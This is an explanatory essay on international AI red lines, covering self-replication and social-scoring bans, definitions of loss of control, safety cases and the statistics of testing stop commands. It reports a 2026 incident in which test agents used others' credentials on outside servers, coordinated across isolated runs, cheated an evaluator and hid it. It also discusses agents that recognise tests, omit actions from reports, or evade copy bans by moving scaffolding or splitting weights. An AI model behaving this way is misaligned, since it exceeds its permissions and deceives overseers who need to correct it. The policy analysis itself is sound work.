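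Because nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably, companies mostly use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines these as specific abilities that may pose unacceptable risks without countermeasures. Under a safety standard, the laboratory would have to test and filter the model in specified ways, and could sell any model that passed. A moratorium would stop the release for a fixed period or until some condition was met. Under a red line, the laboratory could not release a model that gives this help, however useful it was to chemists.

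Red lines are easy to confuse with capability thresholds. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* groups the two together, as measurable points at which dangerous scenarios become possible. In 2024, leading AI companies pledged in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", an exception that a red line does not have. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the policies METR first studied all used capability thresholds, for example for autonomous replication. A company that passes such a threshold can usually add protections and carry on, so a politician who says that the industry already has red lines is mostly talking about thresholds.

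### Uses, behaviours and types of system

A ban on a use limits what people do with AI. For example, an employer may not use AI to watch staff through their webcams. A ban on a behaviour limits what the system does, whatever its user wants. Under such a ban, an AI agent may not switch on a stranger's webcam, even if that would help with a legitimate request. A ban on a type of system goes further and forbids anyone to build or keep an AI that can take over webcams. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, distinguishes uses from behaviours but does not treat types of system separately.

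Uses of AI are generally the easiest to observe because they leave traces outside the company that made the AI. For example, employees notice cameras, and suppliers have contracts and invoices. Secret uses are an exception, since foreign inspectors can't enter a nuclear command centre to check whether an AI system is helping to make decisions. Behaviours leave traces in logs, but the developer usually holds the logs and may not read them for weeks. Types of system are the hardest to observe because inspectors have to infer a system's abilities from tests, unless lawmakers define the type by something they can count, such as training compute.

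Governments can often punish a forbidden use of AI afterwards, as they do with other human conduct. For forbidden behaviours by the AI system itself, the World Economic Forum's contributors would combine penalties with design requirements before release, because a fine does little good if the harm is permanent.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

#### Earlier statements

Chinese and Western scientists drew up an early list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they opposed AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, unduly increase their own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. They also opposed systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators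 about any of these behaviors.

Ten days later, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on AI. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolution is not binding, and its wording would be hard to apply even if it were. The first condition covers very little, because almost any system could be operated lawfully, even a face-recognition system that a government uses to track dissidents. The second could cover that system, but states would disagree about which risks are undue.

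#### The campaign's demands

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in September 2025, according to a press release from CeSIA (2025), which runs the campaign with The Future Society. More than 200 people signed at the launch. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Another 11 are former heads of state and ministers, who can no longer commit a government.

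The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call itself doesn't name any. The website gives ten examples but says that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific ones:

- **Uses:** AI control of nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, AI posing as a human, sexual or manipulative content involving children, and superhuman persuasion of large populations.
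- **Behaviours:** uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication or self-improvement without human authorisation, and AI that people cannot immediately shut down once they lose control of it.

Leaving the lines out of the call made it easier to sign, but signatories may have had very different bans in mind. Some of the examples also need much more work. The cyberattack example includes finding and exploiting unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Under that wording, an unchanged model could cross the line because network administrators installed updates more slowly than before.

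The campaign wants any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee the treaty. Its call sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for a working agreement, but the steps suggested on its website would only begin negotiations by then, through a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers.

#### What governments have adopted

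With less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on the list of prohibitions. The September statement published by the President of Finland contains no prohibitions. It comes closest to the campaign's other two pillars, since it calls for exploring an international institution.

The campaign had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February and that the UN's Geneva meeting in July would produce a set of clear, verifiable ones. It reports that in its first six months it held six workshops in five countries and had contact with diplomats from over twenty. The same six areas of risk came up at every workshop. This is some evidence that people worry about the same things, but little evidence about whether their governments would accept the same wording.

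Some of the examples overlap with rules that predate the campaign. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's AI convention will bind the states that join it, but it requires them only to consider whether certain uses need a ban. The EU's AI Act does ban some uses, but only in the EU.

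Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. The Hugging Face breach was evidently not a serious enough crisis to make such progress possible.

### Four tests for a usable line

The World Economic Forum's contributors think that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and universal. For an inspector or a court, clarity matters most, and it involves four practical tests:

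1. An inspector can tell whether someone has crossed the line.
2. A developer or regulator can test for a crossing before it happens.
3. The line does not catch ordinary software.
4. A company cannot evade it by rewording or slightly redesigning a product.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, calls for red lines defined precisely enough to test whether a system will cross them.

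#### Self-replication without human authorisation

A ban on self-replication is one of the most common proposals, and the OECD website's article describes self-replication as relatively easy to define because copying involves identifiable actions. But the proposed bans differ. Under the World Economic Forum version, AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves, which is a rule about behaviour. The Global Call's example forbids anyone to develop or deploy a system *capable* of doing so without authorisation. The website lists this under behaviours, but it is a ban on a type of system.

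A red line could ban the capability to self-copy or only the behaviour. In July, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to run their own code on another company's servers, and an escaping model would need the same skills. A ban on the capability might therefore cover models that companies already use, while a ban on the behaviour would apply only when a model copied itself.

An inspector could usually tell whether someone had broken the behavioural ban. A model's weights are a large file, and the inspector should be able to tell from the company's logs which account copied it and where it went. If the law required written authorisation from a named person, the inspector could ask to see it. Copies on strangers' computers would be harder to find, but investigators could compare any they found with the original.

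Testing in advance is less reliable. A laboratory could put an agent on a sealed network with a dummy weights file and a server within reach, give it difficult tasks and see whether it copies the file. If it makes no copies in 1,000 independent runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a rate just under that limit, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would still make almost 3,000 copies a day. The agent might also behave better in the test than in real use if it recognises that it is being tested.

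The ban could easily catch ordinary software. When a chatbot becomes busy, cloud software may start ten more copies of it without asking anyone. A coding agent may start several other agents on the same model to share its work. To exempt these products, lawmakers would have to let engineers give permission in advance. They would also need to limit that permission, because otherwise a company could authorise its agent to make any number of copies on any server, and the ban would have no effect.

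Evasion is the most serious problem. If the law defines a copy as a complete set of weights, an agent that runs on a rented model could move its instructions, notes and control program to a new server and keep calling the same model with a stolen password. The agent would keep running even though no weights had moved. A model could also train a smaller one to imitate it, or ten agents could each move a tenth of the weights. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* makes the general point that several agents can together produce a harmful outcome of the kind that red lines are meant to prevent. A rule applied to each agent separately might not cover such an outcome.

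*Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam* describes an online debate about the self-replication red line that quickly became a dispute over definitions and what should count.

#### Social scoring under Article 5

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers social scoring, in which an AI system rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. For example, a city could not refuse a family a nursery place because an AI system had lowered the mother's score for returning library books late.

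An inspector could look at the score, trace its data back to the library and see how the nursery had used it. Deciding whether the treatment is disproportionate takes more judgement, but courts already do this with fines and dismissals. Testing the software beforehand would reveal less, because a library could lawfully use the same program to decide who needs a reminder, so the inspector would have to read the city's plans for the software.

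The ban does not cover most ordinary software. A bank may still use a customer's repayment history to decide on a loan, because the data are relevant to the decision. The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people.

The city couldn't avoid the ban by calling its score a "civic trust indicator", because the ban depends on what the score does. But it could replace the AI system with a fixed table that deducts ten points for every late book. The family would be no better off, and the AI Act would no longer apply, although data protection or discrimination law might.

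| Test | Self-replication, as a ban on behaviour | Social scoring, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector tell? | Usually, if authorisations are in writing | Usually, though a court may have to judge proportionality |
| Can anyone test beforehand? | Partly, with a wide margin of error | Mainly by reading the user's plans |
| Does it spare ordinary software? | Only if it allows standing authorisations | Mostly |
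| Does it resist evasion? | Poorly, if only complete weights count | Well against new names, poorly against fixed rules |

The ban on social scoring does somewhat better overall, largely because it depends on what happens to a person. The mother knows she has lost the nursery place and can complain, whereas an agent could copy itself to a rented server without anyone noticing.

### Precise lines and broad lines

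Lawmakers who want to forbid AI self-replication have to choose between a clear rule and one that is hard to evade. If they forbid only copying a complete set of weights to an outside server, companies will know what to avoid, but also how to design around the rule. A ban on "any action by which an AI system prolongs its own existence" would be harder to design around, but it would leave unclear whether an agent may save notes for the next day.

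A ban on "power-seeking" is even harder to make precise. *AI governance through global red lines* asks whether a persuasive answer would count, or an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task. It suggests defining power-seeking roughly as taking an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. An agent that installs a spreadsheet program arguably meets this definition, so the ban's scope would depend on how "substantially" is interpreted.

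The article's more promising suggestion is for regulators to describe definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Incident reports could supply real cases, and The Future Society argues that patterns of incidents can reveal where new boundaries are needed. For example, if a laboratory reported that an agent had saved its notes on an outside server so it could continue after its session ended, regulators could decide whether this counted as self-replication before another agent did the same.

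States could also agree on a broad prohibition and leave the technical details to a body that updates them. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from CeSIA, recommends this kind of mechanism and compares it to the EU's Code of Practice, which is more flexible than the AI Act itself. Engineers could then add a new method of copying to the definition without renegotiating a treaty. But the ban's scope could change after states signed, so they would probably fight over who sat on the technical body.

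That body could set limits that are too weak or ban models too early. The CeSIA agenda warns that companies' own red lines are often weak or vague, so companies can easily reinterpret a limit when their next model reaches it. It also warns against premature bans. OpenAI's caution about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 was reasonable given what people knew, but a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

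### Measurable thresholds at the Athens Roundtable

A numerical threshold seems to avoid the dilemma, since it is precise and regulators can adjust it. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed such thresholds at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises the closed session, in which participants proposed red lines in seven areas. The proposals had notable support but no consensus.

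For manipulation, participants suggested uplift studies, which compare what people can do alone, what they can do with AI and what the AI can do by itself. Suppose human writers change the minds of 10 out of 100 readers, writers using AI change 14, and the AI alone changes 25. A law that banned any system more than twice as persuasive as a human writer would ban this one. But with other writers or another topic, humans might persuade 15 readers and the AI 25, and the same system would be legal. The law would therefore have to specify the experiment as well as the threshold.

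Several participants distrusted the demand for numbers altogether. Psychological harm varies between people and often appears late, so they feared that regulators might never act if they had to wait for quantifiable evidence.

For loss of control, participants objected that any threshold for self-improvement would be arbitrary because AI already helps to improve AI, and does so by degrees. But an arbitrary threshold can still work if people can tell when it has been crossed. Driving at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, yet a 50 km/h speed limit works because drivers can see their speed and the police can measure it. The harder problem is measuring an AI's ability in advance. Developers can count training compute before they have a model, but participants noted that this is only a rough guide to ability. Developers can measure ability more directly only once they have a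 model to test.

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Participants in London strongly agreed that fully independent evaluators should test models before deployment. They also wanted stricter rules to apply automatically when a model reached certain capability levels, but didn't say what those levels should be.

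Most participants preferred gradual steps to waiting for an ambitious treaty. Governments could put red lines into purchasing contracts, rules for particular industries and model laws that each country adapts. This is a sensible way to find bad wording, because if a supplier evades a clause in a hospital's contract, the hospital can rewrite it at the next renewal. Participants also suggested that regulators check whether companies keep to their own published limits. Regulators could start quickly, but if those limits are as vague as CeSIA says, many companies would pass without changing anything.

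### Making the developer prove compliance

Some supporters of red lines reply that a line can be fairly broad if the developer has to prove that its system will not cross it. Doubtful cases then count against the developer, who has a reason to stay well away from the line instead of looking for a way around it. The article on the OECD website compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must show before starting a reactor that the chance of an accident is extremely low. That requirement applies even if nobody yet knows how to build a reactor that safe.

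This reply works when the facts are uncertain, but not when the wording of the red line is unclear. If nobody knows whether a model will copy itself, the law can require the developer to find out. But no experiment can settle whether saving notes counts as copying, and while that is unclear, the developer cannot prove that it complies. The regulator still has to define the line, although it may not need to foresee every technical trick.

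Proving that a system will stay within a red line may also be impossible for now. The same article says that developers of many current large language models "probably" cannot do so, because they do not understand the models well enough and users keep finding prompts that get past the safeguards. Testing alone can't provide the proof. CeSIA's agenda mentions aviation's limit of about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that an AI agent met a similar limit, a developer would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

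If a law required that level of proof, a ban on self-replication would in practice be a moratorium on most of today's leading models. Some supporters accept this and think developers should start again with new designs. Governments might agree, but they should understand this effect before they vote, because a ban on self-replication sounds much narrower than a halt to the industry.

A less drastic rule would let developers prove that a system's surroundings limit what it can do. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the computers that hold them can send out only one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights out would take 1,000 days, so the company would have plenty of time to notice and would not have to prove that the model will never try. The World Economic Forum's contributors suggest a similar kind of evidence called a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe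 for a particular use in a particular environment.

This solution does not work for open-weight models, because users choose the environment the models run in. Their developers would have to prove that the model itself would not make unauthorised copies, even after users had modified it, and nobody knows how to do that. A broad ban with the burden of proof on developers could therefore allow the most powerful models on company servers while forbidding much weaker ones that people can download.

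## Banning AI systems that cannot be controlled

Some campaigners want a ban that goes beyond self-replication to cover any AI system that people cannot control. To enforce it, an inspector would need a definition of control. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered one on 21 September 2026, in a brief on the Hugging Face breach. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), people have lost control of an autonomous system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it.

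### Directing, constraining and stopping

The Panel's three verbs describe separate abilities. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order medicines. Staff can direct the agent if it orders what they ask for. They can constrain it if it cannot spend more than €5,000 without a signature, whatever it is trying to buy. They can stop it if it stops ordering when the pharmacist tells it to. If the agent keeps ordering the wrong drug but stays under €5,000 and stops on command, staff can constrain and stop it but cannot direct it.

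The definition leaves unclear how many of these abilities people must lose. A company's lawyer could argue that a system is out of control only when nobody can direct, constrain or stop it, just as someone who "cannot read, write or count" can do none of the three. On that reading, a ban would cover very little. It might not even cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI could presumably have ended the test at any time. If losing one ability is enough, the ban would cover almost every AI system, because every chatbot sometimes ignores an instruction. Lawmakers would do better to set a standard for each ability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, also treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

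A standard that requires AI systems to stop "reliably" needs numbers for how often and how quickly they must stop. If a company's agents stop within ten seconds in 999 of 1,000 attempts, and the company ends 20,000 sessions a day, about 20 agents a day will fail to stop in time. That may be tolerable for agents that draft emails, but not for agents that set the chlorine dose in drinking water, so the required rate should depend on what the system can affect.

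The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives a narrower example, a ban on systems that people cannot immediately terminate once they have lost control. This is easier to apply because an inspector can time a shutdown. The ban would still need a time limit to define "immediately", since an agent that takes 50 actions a second will take 500 in ten seconds. An inspector would also have to establish that people had lost control before asking whether they could stop the system, but under the Panel's definition, whether they can stop it is part of whether they have lost control. It would be simpler to require that people can stop the system at any time.

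### Four hard cases

| Case | Can people direct it? | Can people constrain it? | Can people stop it? | Would the Global Call's wording forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stops on command but hides what it did | No | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Stopping it would be ruinous | Yes | Yes | Only in theory | Probably not |
| Copies run on strangers' machines | Each owner can | The developer cannot | Each owner can; the developer cannot | Depends on who has to be able to stop it |
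| Nobody has tested it under pressure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on who has to prove what |

A ban that covered only AI systems that cannot be stopped would still allow systems that hide what they did. For example, a firm might tell its accounting agent never to pay an invoice before the due date. The agent pays one early and leaves the payment out of its daily summary. It would stop at once if the manager told it to, but she has no reason to do so. The firm could catch the early payment by checking a record that the agent cannot edit, such as the bank statement. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. A United Nations University page reports a similar warning from a UN scientific advisory board that AI deception can lead to loss of control.

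An AI system can become dangerous to switch off even if the off switch still works. Suppose a country lets an AI system run its power grid, and over the next ten years the engineers who could run the grid by hand retire. One command would still switch the system off, but it would also black out ten million homes for days. The software may not have changed since its first year, when switching it off would have caused almost no disruption, so an inspector who examined only the software would miss the problem. A more useful rule would require the operator to keep a fallback and practise using it, for example by running the grid by hand for an hour each month.

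How a ban on uncontrollable AI affects open-weight models depends on who must be able to stop them. Suppose 50,000 people download an open-weight model, and the developer then finds a dangerous fault and asks everyone to delete it. If 99.9% comply, 50 copies remain. A law that requires the developer to be able to stop every copy therefore forbids all open-weight models, including a small one that only translates menus. If the law requires only that each owner can stop their own copy, it permits nearly all of them, including one owned by a criminal with no wish to stop it. Lawmakers have to decide which models are too dangerous for anyone to publish, and they can't avoid that decision by defining control more carefully.

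A developer might have stopped its agent 10,000 times, but always between tasks and never when the agent was a minute from finishing a difficult job. Agents may behave differently during difficult work. When OpenAI's agents were stuck, they went looking for answers on other companies' systems. Without evidence on whether people can stop the agent at such a moment, whether it falls under a ban on systems that people "cannot" stop depends on who has the burden of proof. If the state has to prove that people cannot stop the agent, the agent is legal. If the developer has to prove that they can, it is illegal until someone runs the trials.

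### Why no general test for harm can exist

The burden of proof would matter less if regulators had a program that could check whether any given AI system would do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such checker can work for every program.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly tell which will happen for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict the program's own behavior and then did the opposite, running forever if the procedure answered "halts" and halting if it answered "runs forever". The procedure would therefore be wrong about that program.

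Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that the checker exists. Call it Harm(*R*, *D*). For any program *R* and any input *D*, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running *R* on *D* will harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*. The aim is to find out whether *T* halts on *I*.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone. If that step finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that certainly harms people.
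4. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* halts on *I*, and does none if *T* runs forever, because it never reaches the second routine.
5. Ask the checker about HaltHarm, without running it. The answer "harmful" means that *T* halts, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for any *T* and *I*. Turing proved that impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

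The same construction, with a second routine that ignores a stop command instead of hurting people, proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will obey such a command. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, meaning block it whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) draws on several fields to argue more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

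#### Particular programs

The proof concerns programs in general, but a regulator would examine particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre that studies existential risk, makes this objection by analogy. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints one sentence and finishes.

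One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since supported the objection. Busy beavers are very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 programs with only five internal states that were suspected of running forever, though nobody had yet proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method for busy beavers can exist. But Alfonseca and colleagues also note that the difficulty grows without limit as programs get larger, and a frontier model is far larger than a five-state machine.

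CSER also suggested that engineers could design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. Developers have largely done the opposite, and coding agents now routinely write and run new programs. This makes the 2021 paper's assumption more realistic than it was at the time. A time limit would still defeat the trick in step 3, because anyone can check whether a program halts within an hour by running it on a sealed computer for an hour. Predicting how a program's output will affect people would remain difficult. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, which is a more serious obstacle for a regulator than the theorem.

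### Refusing whatever nobody has shown to be safe

A regulator also doesn't need a correct answer for every system. It can sort applications into "shown to be safe" and "not shown to be safe", and refuse the second group, which would include HaltHarm. This is consistent with the theorem, because a regulator that refused every application would never license a harmful system.

A regulator that follows a fixed procedure and never passes a harmful program must sometimes refuse a harmless one. A procedure that made neither mistake would be the checker that the theorem proves cannot exist.

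The theorem does not establish how often regulators would fail to prove that a harmless system is harmless. Suppose developers submit 200 systems in a year and 190 are harmless. If the regulator's methods can prove 150 of them harmless, the public loses the use of 40. If they can prove only five harmless, it loses 185, perhaps including one that would have found a new antibiotic. The second case is much closer to what regulators could prove about today's neural networks, because engineers understand too little of how the networks work to prove much about them.

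Alfonseca and colleagues expect that banning AI systems that cannot be controlled would continue to mean giving up large benefits. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a machine this restricted could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This argument about usefulness will not persuade someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, and who may therefore find it reasonable to give up those benefits.

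Most legislators will want a standard somewhere between demanding a perfect guarantee and refusing every system. The 2021 paper leaves room for one, since it accepts that people can approximate a solution if they tolerate an error rate, which may be very small but never zero. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to write "guaranteed to be controllable" into a statute, but it is no argument against banning systems whose developers cannot show that the failure rate is below some limit.

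### Making the case for one system in one place

A developer could try to show this with a safety case, the argument that one system is safe in one setting. Suppose a company wants to run 5,000 coding agents inside a bank. It claims that staff can stop any agent before it does serious damage, and has to support four narrower claims:

- Monitoring will alert staff when an agent oversteps its limits. As evidence, the company plants violations and counts how many the monitoring catches.
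- Staff will act on the alert. The company holds unannounced drills.
- The stop command works on a busy agent. The company runs trials.
- No copy is running anywhere else. The company shows which connections the network allows.

The regulator then looks for the weakest claim. At OpenAI, that would have been the second claim, because staff let the test continue after the June alert. A ban based only on whether OpenAI could stop its agents would have missed this weakness.

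A safety case covers the model and the people and machines around it. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, asks for this kind of "system-level assurance". Some of it is fairly easy to provide, because cutting the power to a server stops the model whether or not it cooperates, as long as no copy is running elsewhere. Developers will find it much harder to prove that they can direct a system, because no switch can make an agent do what people want.

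However, the company writes its own safety case and may leave out the claim it can't support, so the regulator needs engineers good enough to notice what is missing. The regulator also needs a new case for each new setting, because evidence about the bank's network does not apply to a hospital's. For a model with thousands of business customers, regulators would probably have to accept one case for each type of setting.

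### What a clean test record can prove

The trials of the stop command will produce a number, and it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose the command fails with an unknown probability *p* each time and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

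(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If the company stops its agents 10,000 times without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the bank's staff then issue 50,000 stop commands a day, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to almost 15 failures a day.

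| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a day at that rate, with 50,000 stop commands |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.05, or one every 20 days |

Three million ten-minute trials would take one machine 57 years, but 1,000 machines could finish them in three weeks. Testing can therefore support quite a strict limit for a fault that shows up quickly and that engineers can trigger deliberately. It helps much less with a fault that appears only after months of work or in a situation nobody thought to test.

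The law would also have to prevent companies from choosing which test results to report. If the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of producing no failures. A company that ran 20 such batches would have a 64% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, which it could show the regulator while withholding the others. Regulators could require companies to register each batch in advance and report every result.

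#### When the system can tell that it is a test

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The trials in OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 were not independent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that the agents communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. If one agent's behaviour can influence a thousand others, a thousand runs may provide little more evidence than one.

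A system that recognises tests breaks the second assumption. If it recognises every test and behaves well only then, it could pass a million trials and still fail every time in real use. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about 100 of the 10,000 trials provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the company can't correct for it without knowing how often the system recognises a test, which is hard to measure.

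The breach gives some support to this possibility. The agents cheated an automatic evaluator and tried to hide it, so they were at least producing their results with the evaluator in mind.

Developers can make tests look more like real work, and they can check samples of real work the way they check test results. The same arithmetic then applies to real use. But the first failures found this way will have happened in real work, so a sensible regulator would start a new system on tasks where a failure would do little harm and extend its permissions as its record grows. A safety case can also rely more on evidence that the model cannot influence, such as a physical limit on the network.

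### The Panel's evidence

These proposals matter only if people might lose control of an AI system, and the Panel's brief treats the Hugging Face breach as one of the clearest real warnings so far that they could. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, says researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people want), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were met that summer in "a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were taking part in a company's tests, but the servers they attacked were real.

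The Panel explains how training can produce such goals. Developers reward a model when it scores well, and the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). More capable models are better at finding these flaws and may be better at hiding what they do. OpenAI calls the breach the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models, which implies that it has found other cases.

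The Panel states most of the limits of its evidence. It does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It relies on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so it cannot fill the gaps in those sources. The brief is an advance unedited version, and the Panel reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

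The breach also doesn't show how a carefully guarded system would have behaved. The Panel says the default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the graver worry is training that leads agents to adopt goals of their own. Both can be true, and one incident can't show how much each contributed. The press release nevertheless describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", a stronger claim than one badly guarded test can support. The Panel's other claim is better supported: stopping these agents doesn't ensure that people will keep control of more capable ones.

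In May, The Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, published a message attributed to Bengio. He wrote that the Panel's members were much more worried about current harms and concentrated power, and that some resisted mentioning loss of control as a plausible consequence of AI deception. Four months later, the Panel put loss of control in the title of its first brief, probably in large part because of the breach.

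### Misalignment or negligence

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel drew the wrong lesson. They object to the Panel choosing this incident first and treating AI agents as a new kind of danger. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result and the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They say that the Panel, by focusing on alignment and technical controls, presents corporate negligence as a technical mystery and shifts the blame from the company to the model.

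In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint about the Panel's preliminary report in July. He did approve of one line in the report, which names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm.

The missing safeguards and the ignored warnings of May and June are good evidence of carelessness. But the critics go too far in saying that nothing failed. OpenAI built a test of attacks on one set of software, but the agents attacked software belonging to someone else. Some agents also refused to join in under much the same conditions, so the conditions alone can't explain the attacks.

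The critics also object to describing AI agents in human terms. In the brief, the Panel says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it then compares some agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and describes others as willing to make a sacrifice for the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the text a model produces before it acts is only plausible output, not a record of intentions. The objection matters less for a ban than for safety cases. An inspector can count unauthorised connections without deciding whether the agent meant to make them, but if the critics are right, a developer cannot prove that an agent is harmless by pointing to its harmless-looking reasoning.

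In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also asked, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, how the Panel secures and demonstrates its independence. The Panel says that its secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review its findings. These statements address its independence from the UN, but not its members' ties to AI companies.

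#### Would liability be enough?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson believe that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives enough grounds for action, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. If they are right, a ban on uncontrollable systems may be unnecessary, because companies would control their agents to avoid paying for the damage they cause.

Courts have given this view some support. A paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) finds that existing private law is broadly adaptable to AI. Judges have so far held companies that develop and deploy AI responsible, examining the companies' conduct rather than whether the AI itself did wrong. The paper warns that AI agents will put new strain on these doctrines.

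In the brief, the Panel accepts that liability can place some of the costs on those responsible, but sees difficulties with causation, with what counts as reasonable care, and with losses too large for one firm to pay. If a company worth €20 billion causes €100 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most a fifth of their losses, and the company had only a fifth of the proper incentive to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

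Under a reasonable-care rule, a company is negligent if it failed to do what a careful company would have done. That rule fits the ignored alert of June well. But if a careful company using every known safeguard would also have lost control, the developer was not negligent, and its victims could recover nothing under the rule. Lawmakers could then make developers pay regardless of fault, or ban the system until someone learns how to control it.

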